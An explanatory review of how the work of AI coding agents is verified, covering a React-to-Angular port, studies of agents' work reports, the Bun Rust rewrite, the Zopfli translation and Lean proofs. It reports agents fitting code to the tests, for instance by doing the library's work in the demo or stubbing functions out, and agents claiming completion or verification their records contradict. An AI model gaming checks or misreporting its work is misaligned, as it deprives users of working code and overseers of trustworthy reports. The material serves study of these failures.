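With access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The exception was a GPT-5.5 run that opened the test command's help page but never ran the tests. Its library later passed 161 of them.

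In four of the 11 high-scoring runs, all by Claude, the demo used the library for all four features. The tests seem to have helped in these runs as a developer would hope. Claude's libraries had passed 165 to 189 tests without access to the suite, and the libraries in these four runs passed all 222.

In the other seven runs, the demo did some of the library's work itself. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library. It scored 221, and its final message listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" among what it had implemented.

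### The audit and the no-op check

Ma and colleagues audited selection, sorting, resizing and arrow-key navigation. For each feature in each run, they looked in the library for code that stores and changes the relevant state, such as the set of selected rows. They then counted the places where the demo used in the tests imported or called that code. They did not count imports of type definitions alone, because a type definition doesn't implement the feature.

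If the demo called the library code for a feature, they classed the feature as coming from the library. If the code existed but the demo never called it, they classed the code as unused. If the library only drew the controls, or had nothing for the feature, they classed the code as missing. Across the seven runs, they found 12 unused implementations and eight missing ones. Arrow-key navigation came from the library in all but one of the 11 high-scoring runs, perhaps because the React version already packages it as a keyboard handler.

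The researchers then used a no-op check, which replaces a piece of code with code that does nothing. They compared one run from each agent, both of which had scored 222 and passed all 29 resizing tests. In Claude's library, the `setColumnWidth` method calculates and stores a column's new width. The researchers made it return immediately but kept its name and types so the program still compiled. When they reran the 29 tests, 12 failed.

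GPT-5.5's library had an equivalent method. After the researchers disabled it, all 29 tests still passed. The demo had its own resizing function, which added the dragged distance to the current width and enforced a minimum.

Repeating the check on all 12 unused implementations changed no test results. Disabling each of three implementations that the demos did use, including Claude's resizing code, broke 7 to 15 tests.

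If tests fail after this change, they depended on the disabled code. If none fail, the code may be unused, or the demo may call it while the tests don't check its effect. Counting the calls shows which. But the count can favour the agent, because a demo could call a library function and still do the real work itself. Only three of the 24 features classed as coming from the library in the high-scoring runs had a no-op check, and none of those was selection or sorting. More than seven runs could therefore be affected.

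The check does not show that the unused code was wrong. GPT-5.5's resizing code might work if a programmer imported it. The researchers could have connected these libraries to their own demos, as they did for the runs without tests, but they don't report doing so.

Passes give no evidence about whether an unused library is correct. The tests never run it, so a pass is equally likely whether the library is correct or wrong. In the formula from the first section, *s* therefore equals *f*, and the result reduces to *p*, the probability before testing that the library is correct.

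### A habit of the agents or a gap in the suite

Ma and colleagues attribute both failures to the lack of a disposition they call validation self-awareness. A competent engineer tries out a product as its users will, without being told to. The agents without tests never tried their libraries in a browser as a user would. The agents with tests, on this account, considered the work done once it passed the supplied check.

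The task required both a table that behaves like the React one and a reusable library that provides that behaviour, but the suite checked only the behaviour. A simpler explanation is that an agent working through failing tests gets no signal about a requirement none of them covers, and so may neglect it whatever its general habits. A check that disabled the library and expected failures would have rejected all seven demos.

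This explains why the scores were uninformative, but not why the agents disregarded a written instruction. All of them had the same task description, which required reusable building blocks. Five runs contained both library code for a feature and a second version of it in the demo, which looks like more work than calling the library code. In three GPT-5.5 runs, the agent finished by describing the work as complete even though the library code for most of the audited features was unused or missing.

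The agents also left out other parts of the work when they had the tests. Claude's three runs without the tests included 10 or 11 files of its own unit tests and a file for packaging the library. None of its six runs with the tests had either, even when the demo used the library throughout. The missing packaging file is weaker evidence, because most of the runs with the tests also used a different build tool.

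The agents' comments don't reliably indicate what they delivered. One GPT-5.5 run planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked three of the four features. But a Claude run that looked for "the minimum implementation needed" to satisfy the tests delivered a demo that used the library for everything.

The comparison between conditions is also weaker because agents without the tests did not need a demo that covered every feature, so they had little opportunity to move the library's work into one. The zeros for those runs in the table are for demos that the researchers wrote. A fairer comparison would have required a full demo from every agent in both conditions.

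Closing the gap in the test suite would help distinguish the two explanations. If the gap was the whole cause, agents would connect their libraries and the problem would end, whereas if the cause is a general habit, they would neglect some other requirement that the tests don't cover. The researchers suggest adding a structural check in future work but haven't tried it. SpecBench's method of holding back some tests would probably not have exposed the problem, because any of the 222 tests held back would have run against the same demo.

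The experiment covers one task and two agents, with three runs per cell. In runs with access to the tests, GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in five of six, compared with two of six for Claude. Grouped by prompt, the agents did so in five of six runs without the caution and two of six with it. In either comparison, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if there were no real difference. The study shows that a full score can come from code outside the deliverable, but not how often this happens or which agent is more prone to it. Its authors also leave open how common it is.

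### Reports that describe a different version

A final message can also describe work that the agent did but did not deliver. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents create or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agent could submit several versions and get feedback on a few example cases. The benchmark then froze one version, recorded its files and software environment, confirmed that neither had changed, and ran that version on held-out cases.

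In one of the 25 tasks, the agent had to improve a program that operates a desktop computer. GPT-5.5's third version scored 40 on the example cases, and later versions scored 20 and 30, so the benchmark froze the third. The final report described improvements to a file called `run_harness.py`, including safer file writing and support for a special marker at the start of some text files. Those changes were in the fourth version, but the file in the frozen version was byte-for-byte identical to the one GPT-5.5 had started with. The benchmark's rule had chosen the version, which may help explain the mismatch, but a reader of the report would still have expected features that the frozen version lacked.

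Wang and colleagues compared 61 final reports with the agents' recorded actions, files and feedback. AI agents proposed the labels for this comparison, and the researchers reviewed them. The records contradicted nine reports, six from tasks to create an agent and three from tasks to improve one. All nine were among the 40 reports in which agents claimed completion. In the other 21, agents acknowledged partial completion or failure.

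In four of the six creation cases, the agent reported that the code worked or that it had verified the code, but it had never run the relevant code in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final main file of a bug-repair agent produced the required reports on both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version GPT-5.6 Sol had run.

However, a report that matches the records is little evidence that the program is good. The best coding agent in the main comparison averaged only 19.1 out of 100 on the held-out cases for creation tasks. Most reports could accurately describe the agent's work even though the program failed on new cases. Wang and colleagues did not count such a failure against a report that described only tests on the example cases.

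Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports in ordinary use. They randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between developers and coding agents in public repositories. They took one report from each session where they could and excluded unsuitable ones, which left 435. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%).

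AgentSWE's rate was 15%, but the two studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues counted only contradictions, whereas Yang and colleagues also counted claims that the records did not establish, some of which may have been true. The 37% also includes any report with one wrong count among many correct statements. The developers in SWE-chat volunteered to share their logs, so their sessions may not be typical of other work.

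The researchers separately examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 12 credited a result to the wrong version, but the sample includes only problems that a user noticed, and a wrong version may be easy to overlook.

In one of those 12 cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed on an older version, and the new one hadn't started. In another, the agent said a fix was already in a pull request, but the project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix.

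An agent can also do real work that passes its tests, then deliver it to the wrong place. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, but the pull request the user cared about tracked a branch in a contributor's copy, so the user hadn't received the changes.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It found 87% of the claims the researchers labelled unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were right. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were right. The detector could help a reviewer decide what to check, but the researchers note that its errors and those in their labels may overlap. Because it only checks the report against the records, it would not flag an accurate report of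 inadequate testing.

### Tying a result to the delivered code

Testers can remove one source of mismatch between the tested code and the deliverable by building and testing only the submitted version in a fresh environment, as the revised SWE-Bench Pro does.

A clean build of an agent's whole Angular workspace would still have scored 221 or 222, because the demo was part of the submission. To test the library itself, the tester would need to build it alone and install it in a new application. The run that delivered a single file had no library to install.

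A recorded version identifier lets a recipient check that the delivered files match the tested files. One common identifier is a digest, a short string computed from the files' contents that, in practice, changes whenever the files change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties each verdict to the versions of the artifact and the verifier, and to the environment in which the check ran. A corrected program counts as a new version, so the verdict on an earlier version doesn't apply to it.

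Such a record would have revealed the mismatch between GPT-5.5's third and fourth versions and the health check on the older production build. It would not have revealed the unused Angular code, because one digest would cover both the library and the demo. *LoopSkill* (2026) describes a system that computes separate digests for the program, the report and each piece of evidence, and accepts a result only if they are consistent. According to the paper, this check links the report to the right program but does not prove that the patch fixes the issue.

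Timing also matters because an agent may edit the code after its last test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) accepts an agent's claim that it verified its work only if it ran a relevant check on the delivered files after its final change to the source. Passing the benchmark's official tests does not make up for a missing check. Under this rule, agents made unsupported claims in 22 of 510 runs without the paper's proposed system and 32 of 510 with it, a difference that chance could explain. A single AI assistant reviewed the claims, so these counts are tentative.

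Tests should also reach the program through its public interface, the part its users will use. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives this instruction to an agent that checks another agent's work. The checking agent must use the real command, web address or screen, and must not call internal functions or write its own version of the logic. If it can't run the decisive check, it must report the requirement as unverified.

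The tests in the Microsoft experiment used a real interface, clicking and dragging in a browser. But a component library's direct users are programmers who import it, so a suitable test would start with an application that imports the built package. The researchers' hand-written demos for the runs without tests came close to this. Each took between about 1,200 and 3,400 lines of code, partly because the agents had designed their libraries differently. To automate such a test, a team would need to specify the names and inputs of the library's functions in advance. It would also have to keep its own application from supplying behaviour the library lacks, the mistake that added 22 passes to one score.

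A tester can run the no-op check without a new application. For each required feature, the tester disables the delivered code that should provide it, reruns the tests and expects some to fail. In the leap-year example, tests that mistakenly import Python's own `isleap` would still pass with the delivered `is_leap` disabled, revealing the error.

The check can't show that the code is correct or that the tests are thorough. The faulty leap-year function would pass it, because disabling that function makes the tests for 2000 and 2024 fail.

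## Bun and Zopfli: checking a translated program against the original

Test results are most convincing when the program already exists in another language. Suppose a company has used a C version of the leap-year function for years and wants it in Python. A tester can run both versions on any year and compare the answers, without writing down the right answer or trusting a model to supply it. This is called differential testing, and the original program serves as the test oracle. The tester can also keep trying new inputs, so an agent can't fit its code to a fixed list.

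Another advantage of an established program is that it often has a test suite that existed before the agent started work. Such a suite was used to decide whether the port of Bun was ready to merge. For Zopfli, a smaller program, researchers compared the translation directly with the original.

### Porting Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser and includes a package manager and a test runner. Most of its code was in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Memory-management mistakes had caused many crashes and leaks, and the Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he moved the program to Rust. He discloses that Anthropic acquired Bun in December 2025, that he works for Anthropic, and that he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model. He therefore has an interest in the port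 being seen as a success.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner was the only engineer on the port, which took 11 days in May 2026 and used about 50 agent workflows. Up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once, and their usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

The agents first wrote a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. They then translated 1,448 files, keeping the Rust close to the original. One agent wrote each file, and two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the first agent's reasoning. None of the code worked at this stage. The agents then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, and some did so by replacing functions with empty stubs. This stopped after Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it.

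### What the existing tests decided

Bun's tests are TypeScript programs that run on Bun itself, so they could test the Rust version without being translated. They also test the program that users install, unlike the tests in the React-to-Angular port, which often ran a demo that bypassed the library. On Linux, the suite made about 1.39 million checks in 60,624 tests. The agents fixed failures until every test passed on six platforms, and Sumner then merged the port into Bun's main code. He reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, and he checked by hand that they were really running. This check was worthwhile because the agents had also translated the test runner.

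These were in-loop tests, so the agents could have fitted the code to them. The risk was smaller than in SpecBench, because the agents had translated the whole program from its source before they ran any test. Bun's suite was also far denser, with one test for about every nine lines of Zig, compared with one in-loop test for every 96 to 844 lines in SpecBench's tasks.

Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report, say that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's statement about skipped and deleted tests doesn't rule this out, but some changes could have been legitimate. For example, one test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables and required an error. The Rust version uses less stack space, so it read the file without an error and failed the test.

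Sumner considered the pass enough to merge the port, but not yet enough to release it. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuous fuzzing, in which a program feeds generated inputs to Bun's parsers to find faults. The fuzzer ran the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the Rust version from 17 June, and Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, found evidence of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code.

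Willison reports that the stable release, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, had cited the long wait as a reason for scepticism. He also found that open pull requests from Bun's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The increase suggests a lot of unfinished work, but it doesn't show how much of that work concerned faults in the port.

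### Faults that the tests missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did, and the team had fixed them all. One regression per 28,000 lines of Zig is a low rate for such a fast rewrite, but the count includes only faults that someone had noticed before the stable release. Sumner says most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently, and he describes four.

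| What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|
| Live page updates broke in some React projects | Rust removes `debug_assert!` checks from release builds, and this one contained a call the program needed |
| `Blob.text()` crashed on some UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes | The Zig code ignored the last byte, but the Rust function stopped the program |
| Some large projects exceeded a limit of 270,272 long file names | The port contained a temporary block size of 64 where the original used 2,048 |
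| `bun update -i` showed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr" | The Rust code processed colour markers after inserting the name, not before |

The first fault did not exist in debug builds, so no test of a debug build could have found it. The others appear only with particular inputs, and running both versions on them would have made the difference obvious. But Sumner doesn't describe any large-scale comparison of the two versions' outputs. The agents used the original mainly as source code to read.

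One outside user, the database company Prisma, compared the last Zig release with the Rust version by running a script known to leak memory. The Zig release passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. Prisma had also seen database connections lock up in the older version after a restart, and in its tests the Rust version recovered.

### Translating Zopfli one function at a time

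Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Syzygy*, relied much more on running the original program. Their system, also called Syzygy, translated Google's compression library Zopfli, which has just over 3,000 lines and 98 functions, from C to Rust. The translation mostly used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini models, took about 15 hours and cost about $2,500.

Syzygy first runs the C program on 26 inputs and records what each function receives, returns and changes. It also records facts, such as array lengths, that Rust code has to state but C code often leaves out. It then translates the functions one by one, starting with those that don't depend on others.

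For each function, the model writes several Rust versions, and Syzygy keeps the ones that compile. The model also writes code to convert the recorded C values into Rust values. A Rust version passes if it turns the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs. If none passes, the model sees how the results differed and tries again.

One C function, for example, takes the next free node from a pool. The first Rust version also moved the pool's position forward by one. The position had not changed in the recorded C run, so the test failed and the model removed the extra step.

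When the researchers left out these tests and required only that the code compile, the translated program crashed on the input "Hello, World". But the tests covered only functions. The researchers wrote the data structures by hand and found a mistake in a translated macro by reading it.

When the cheaper GPT-4o wrote most of the code, every function passed its tests, but the program crashed on some long inputs. In *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, a later thesis that covers the same project, Jain (2026) warns that even if each translated function matches the original, the whole program may not match on inputs that the recorded runs never exercised.

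The researchers therefore compared the finished programs on 1,000,000 random strings, from 10 to 10 million characters long. Some of these crashed the Rust version because of a fault in the code that divides data into blocks, which the original 26 inputs had not exposed. The model fixed the fault with a small change, and the program then passed on all 1,000,000 strings.

### Three failures in a million

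By the 3/*n* rule, a million random trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. The trials were random, and the C program supplied a reference result for each, but the rule's other assumptions hold less well.

The program changed after the first run, so the million inputs were no longer a fresh sample. One small repair is very different from fitting a program to a million answers, and the true failure rate may well be below the bound. Testing the repaired program on another million strings would have been the proper way to establish this. It would have taken only computer time, because the original program could supply the answers.

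The bound also depends on the test strings resembling what people compress. It may not apply to web pages and program files, which have a structure that random strings mostly lack. Long inputs, on which the GPT-4o version had crashed, were also rare. The million strings totaled just over 20 GB, so at most about 2,000 could have been close to the maximum length. Even 2,000 passes at that length would only put the failure rate for such inputs below 0.15%.

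Finally, the rule counts only failures that the comparison can detect. Shetty and colleagues write that they compared compression ratios. Two programs can shrink a file by the same amount and still produce different data, and one of the results might not decompress. The thesis defines equivalence as equal observable outputs, so the actual check may have been stricter. A tester could find out whether the outputs are identical by comparing the compressed files byte for byte.

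Even with these reservations, a million comparisons are much stronger evidence than a few tests written by the same model that wrote the code. They would almost certainly expose a fault that affected one random string in 10,000. That is good reason to accept the translation for someone who can tolerate a rare failure on similar inputs.

### What agreement with the original leaves open

A comparison can't show for certain that the two programs behave the same on inputs that nobody tried. Running the million strings executed 95% of the lines in Zopfli's C code and 83% of its branches. Jain considers 5.9% of the branches unreachable, which leaves about 11% that some input might reach but none of these strings did.

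Agreement also can't reveal a fault that the translation copied from the original. If the old leap-year function counted 1900 as a leap year, a Python version that did the same would match it on every input. Bun's port copied such a mistake, a reference to one position past the end of a list. It surfaced only because the wrong block size let real projects reach it. Rust's bounds check then stopped the program, but the Zig builds for macOS and Linux had no such check and would have written past the end.

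Two programs can give the same results at very different speeds. With both compiled for speed, the Rust version of Zopfli took 1.47 times as long as the C version on repeated characters and 3.67 times as long on random strings. Sumner measured the new Bun as 2% to 5% faster than the old one on most of his benchmarks.

The compiler provides stronger evidence of memory safety than the tests do. Syzygy forbids "unsafe" Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler doesn't enforce all of its memory rules. If the compiler and libraries are sound, the translated code can't write past the end of an array on any input, tested or not. It can still crash, as it did on the first run of the million strings.

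Bun has weaker protection because about 4% of its Rust code is inside unsafe blocks, and it still depends on large C and C++ libraries. The reviewing agents caught one case in which the Rust code compiled but freed memory that a C library was still using.

Matching behaviour also doesn't make a program easier to maintain. Sumner kept the Rust close to the Zig so that his team would recognise it, and planned to make it more like ordinary Rust later. But a faithful port keeps the old design. *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) describes the results of Sumner's early approach to programming as mediocre engineering. Kelley created Zig, so he isn't a neutral critic either.

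### Why new features are different

Bun 1.4 also added new features, including an image feature called `Bun.Image`. The Zig version has no equivalent, so there is no earlier output to compare with. Someone has to decide what the feature should do, for instance when an image file is damaged, and write tests for it. If the same agent writes both the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can again affect both.

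Bug fixes pose a similar problem. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes. On the inputs that trigger them, the original gives the wrong answer, so the new version should give a different one.

A tester can sometimes check a translated program against a program other than the original. Bun aims to be a drop-in replacement for Node.js, an older JavaScript runtime. According to Bun's release notes, version 1.4 passes 1,517 more of Node's own tests than version 1.3. A tester could also run the same script on Bun and Node and compare the results.

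The previous version is also useful for checking ordinary changes, because most of its behaviour should stay the same. SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests check some of that behaviour, and a tester could check far more by running the old and new versions on generated inputs. But the tester would still need a specification to tell which differences are intended.

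## Verina and VeriBench: machine-checked proofs in place of tests

If someone writes a program's specification in a formal language, a computer can check a proof that the program meets the specification on every input it covers, including untested ones. Such a specification usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which specifies what must be true of the result.

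Lean 4 is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a single file can hold a program, its specification and the proof. Here is a faulty Lean function for finding the largest number in a list:

```lean
def maximum (xs : List Int) : Int :=
  xs.foldl max 0
```

The function starts from 0, goes through the list and keeps the largest value so far. It passes tests on [3, 1, 2], [5] and [4, 9, 9], but for [−2, −1] it returns 0 instead of −1.

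A correct version has to satisfy this theorem:

```lean
theorem maximum_correct (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) :
    maximum xs ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ maximum xs
```

The precondition is that the list is not empty. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and no number in the list exceeds it. The faulty function returns 0 for [−2, −1], and 0 is not in that list, so the theorem is false for this function and has no valid proof. A prover can disprove it with that list as a counterexample.

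If the function starts from the first number in the list instead, the theorem is true. After the function reads that number, the value it keeps is in the list and no number read so far exceeds it. At each later number, the function either keeps its current value or replaces it with the new, larger number, so both conditions still hold. They therefore hold at the end of a list of any length.

Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of the proof. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first. Each retry against tests gives a wrong program another chance to pass, but no program that violates the theorem can pass a sound kernel's check. If the theorem correctly states what the user wants, *f* in the first section's formula is therefore zero.

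### What the two benchmarks ask for

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collects 189 short programming problems in Lean and scores three tasks separately. For each task, the model receives a description in English and the function's name and types. In one task it writes the program, which has to pass tests. In another it writes the specification. In the third it also receives a program and a specification, and has to prove that the program meets the specification. Lean checks the proof, and the benchmark rejects any proof that contains `sorry`, which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing step.

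In one problem, the program removes the element at position *k* from an array. The precondition is that *k* is smaller than the array's size. The postcondition is that the result is one element shorter, the elements before *k* are unchanged, and the later ones have moved one place left.

A model's specification should accept the same programs as the reference specification. Verina first tries to prove that the two agree, but this rarely succeeds, so tests decide most of the score. For example, a test that removes the last element exposes a precondition that wrongly excludes the last position. These tests are incomplete. When *VeriScale* (2026) added more, GPT-5.5's specification score fell from 68.8% to 44.4%. Its program score fell from 96.8% to 86.2%, which suggests that about 11% of the programs that had passed were wrong.

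OpenAI's o3 did best among the general-purpose models in the original study. With one attempt per task, it wrote correct programs for 72.6% of the problems and correct specifications for 52.3%, but proved only 4.9% of the theorems. Proof scores rose quickly after that study.

| Date | System | Verina's 189 theorems |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3, one attempt | 4.9% proved |
| 2025 | Goedel Prover V2, one attempt | 11.2% proved |
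| 2025 | Best result with 64 rounds of revision | 20.1% proved |
| December 2025 | Aristotle | 84.7% proved, 12.2% disproved |
| May 2026 | Aleph | 100% |

The last two results are companies' claims about their own systems. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports 160 proofs and 23 disproofs. Shanker (2025) announced this result on 3 December in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026) says that the Verina team confirmed Aleph's score.

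Each of Aristotle's disproofs means that one of the benchmark's programs violates the specification the benchmark gives for it. One such program selects the *k* most frequent numbers in a list, but the program and its specification treat ties differently, as in [4, 1, 2, 1, 4], where 4 and 1 both appear twice. If all 23 disproofs are right, a score of 100% is possible only if disproofs count as successes or the problems are corrected.

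In the version of *VeriBench* that Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) describe, an agent receives a Python file but no specification. It has to translate the file into Lean and write tests, theorems and proofs, so it must work out what to prove. The benchmark has 884 tasks, but the main results cover a core set of 176 reference files.

An agent's skill score is the geometric mean of three numbers: whether its file compiles, the share of its theorems that it proves without gaps, and how closely those theorems match the reference ones. A language model rates the match. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, scored

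(1.000 × 0.237 × 0.102)^(1/3) ≈ 0.29

All of its files compiled, but it proved less than a quarter of its own theorems, and those theorems seldom matched the reference theorems. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 came second with 0.22. On average, only 57% of the theorems in the reference files have full proofs. Miranda and colleagues also point out that a proof about the Lean version does not certify the original Python, because the two may behave differently.

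### The case for requiring proofs

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that passing tests is no longer enough to measure progress. Researchers have strengthened the tests in HumanEval and SWE-bench several times, and each time they found incorrect programs that had passed the earlier tests. Even a stronger suite checks only a finite list of inputs, whereas a proof covers every input the specification allows.

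No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is correct, or even whether it will stop. A proof checker avoids this problem because it only has to check a proof supplied for one program. An incorrect program can't have a valid proof that it meets a correct specification, although some correct programs will also lack one.

This would also make proofs a better training signal than tests, because a model could earn an undeserved reward only through a flawed specification or a fault in the checker. A specification is easier to review than a test suite because it defines the requirement instead of giving examples of it. Writing a specification takes a lot of work, but a benchmark can reuse it for every later model. Amrollahi and colleagues don't claim that all software can be verified or that developers should abandon tests.

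The argument that a checked proof would establish much more than a test pass is convincing, but the experiment is less informative about how often tests miss incorrect programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs from the specifications in Verina and an earlier, 153-task version of VeriBench. If a program passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 more to prove it incorrect.

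On Verina, 142 of Opus's programs passed the tests. Opus proved 29 of them correct and none wrong, leaving 113 undecided. GPT-5.1 proved 35 of 136 correct. On VeriBench, each model proved one program correct. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the undecided programs are probably correct, so the experiment shows how hard these models found it to write proofs, and doesn't show that the tests accepted wrong programs. The proof search was also fairly weak, since each response was limited to 4,096 tokens.

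The paper also formalises six bugs from SWE-bench that the projects' own tests had missed. One was in a SymPy function that lists derangements, which are rearrangements where no item stays in its original place. The function compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original, so when given [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0], even though neither item had moved. The Lean specification is essentially one line requiring an accepted candidate to differ from the original at every position.

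The fixed code satisfies that rule on every input, while the faulty code violates it on some unsorted lists. But testing the rule on random unsorted lists would very likely also have exposed the bug, which means much of the benefit came from stating the rule. The specification is deliberately one-sided, so a function that rejects every candidate would satisfy it. The researchers chose the six from about 20 attempts, some of which relied on assumptions that didn't hold in the rest of the repository.

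### Proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose the `maximum` theorem required only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. The faulty function satisfies this, because the value it keeps is never smaller than any number it has read. Lean would accept a proof, even though the function returns 0 for [−2, −1].

Such errors are common even in specifications written by experts. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 problems adapted from HumanEval, and found arguably wrong reference specifications for 80 of them. CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 15 cases, the specification used "A and B" where it should have used "if A, then B". For example, "if the list is non-empty, return its largest number" would become "the list is non-empty, and the program returns its largest number", which no program can satisfy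 for an empty list.

A specification that is too strict causes false fails, and one that is too weak causes false passes. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 produced accepted proofs for 104 of CLEVER's problems, but 34 of those problems had flawed specifications. About a third of the accepted proofs did not establish what the problem asked for, although some of the programs may have been correct anyway. Claude proved its programs correct for 70 of the 78 problems with no known flaws. Earlier systems had done very poorly on CLEVER, but agents can now usually supply the proof for short functions with sound specifications.

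Models can also write the specifications. In its first run, Claude wrote 161 specifications and later found faults in only ten. It was judging its own specifications, though the researchers looked through its work for evident errors. When one agent writes both the specification and the program, misreading the task can still affect both, as it can with generated tests.

A specification can also have a precondition that no input meets, in which case every function satisfies it. The `maximum` theorem would have this flaw if it applied only to lists that are both empty and non-empty. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) uses constructed examples to show that a specification can pass every test of its postcondition even though its precondition excludes all the inputs the program must handle. The examples don't show how often models make this mistake.

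### Faults outside the proof

Early in 2026, Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, used Claude Code to write a Lean version of the compression library zlib. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the work took about 660 sessions over two months. The main theorem, shown in slides from Lean (2026), is that compressing any data up to a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original. Testing random strings, as was done with Zopfli, could not establish this, however many were tested.

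But the theorem doesn't show that the compressed data is smaller or that other programs can read it, because two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. The Lean library also passed a test suite, which can check both properties.

An outside programmer then fuzzed the library and found two faults, described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The other was in archive-handling code that had no specification, and it let an attacker make the program unavailable. The post reports no memory faults in the library's own code in 105 million runs.

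One commenter in a Hacker News thread started by bumbledraven (2026) called the post's title unfair because the fuzzing had found no error in the proven code. That is right about the proof, but a user who installs the library also runs the runtime and the archive code. The result is still impressive. John Regehr, a compiler researcher, compared it with his fuzzing of CompCert, a verified C compiler, about 15 years earlier (regehr, 2026). He and his colleagues found faults in CompCert's unverified parts, but none of the optimisation errors they found in every other compiler they tested.

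The checker can be wrong as well. Amrollahi and colleagues considered kernel faults too rare to be a practical way to cheat. In August 2026, however, Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* reported that malicious code could make Lean's kernel accept a proof that 0 = 1. A month later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed a bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. A patch was available for that bug. An agent is unlikely to exploit such a fault by accident, but training that rewards accepted proofs could reinforce doing so. Checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel reduces the risk, and Lean's developers list several such kernels.

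Even with a perfect checker, a proof doesn't cover the compiler, the operating system or the processor unless someone has verified those too. Most software also has no formal specification to check it against. Verina's reference programs have a median length of nine lines, and their specifications have a median length of four. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) uses 500 theorems from real Lean projects, but the projects' developers had already written them. To prove the Angular table in the Microsoft experiment correct, someone would first have to formalise the behaviour of both the table and the browser.

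### Reasoning about patches without running them

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tried a less demanding method on ordinary repositories. An agent reads two patches and decides, without running the code, whether they would give the same results on the project's tests. It must fill in a template stating what each patch changes, how each test would run with each patch, and either a test whose result differs or why none does.

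In one example from Django, two patches are meant to print the last two digits of a year. The first calls `format(year, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters, and the second computes the remainder after dividing by 100. The first patch crashes because the file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date. Without the template, the model labeled the patches equivalent. It found the difference when it had to trace the calls.

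In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 compared 200 agent-written patches with the developers' fixes. Half of the patches were correct according to the benchmark's tests. The model judged 93% of the patches correctly with the template, 87% when it explored the repository without the template, and 86% in a single call with no exploration. The template cut the number of errors from 26 to 14 compared with exploration alone, so it seems to account for most of the improvement over a single call.

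Ugare and Chandra call the completed template a certificate, but no program checks its claims the way Lean checks the steps of a proof. The model sometimes guessed what a library function did from the function's name, or noticed a real difference and dismissed it. The 93% is an estimate of how often the model's verdicts are right on patches like these.

As with a test suite, the chance that an approved patch is correct depends on how many patches are correct to begin with. If the model correctly judges 93% of correct patches and 93% of wrong ones, a patch it approves has a 93% chance of being correct when half of all patches are correct, and a 77% chance when only a fifth are. On a separate set of 170 harder pairs, the model judged 17% of the non-equivalent pairs to be equivalent.

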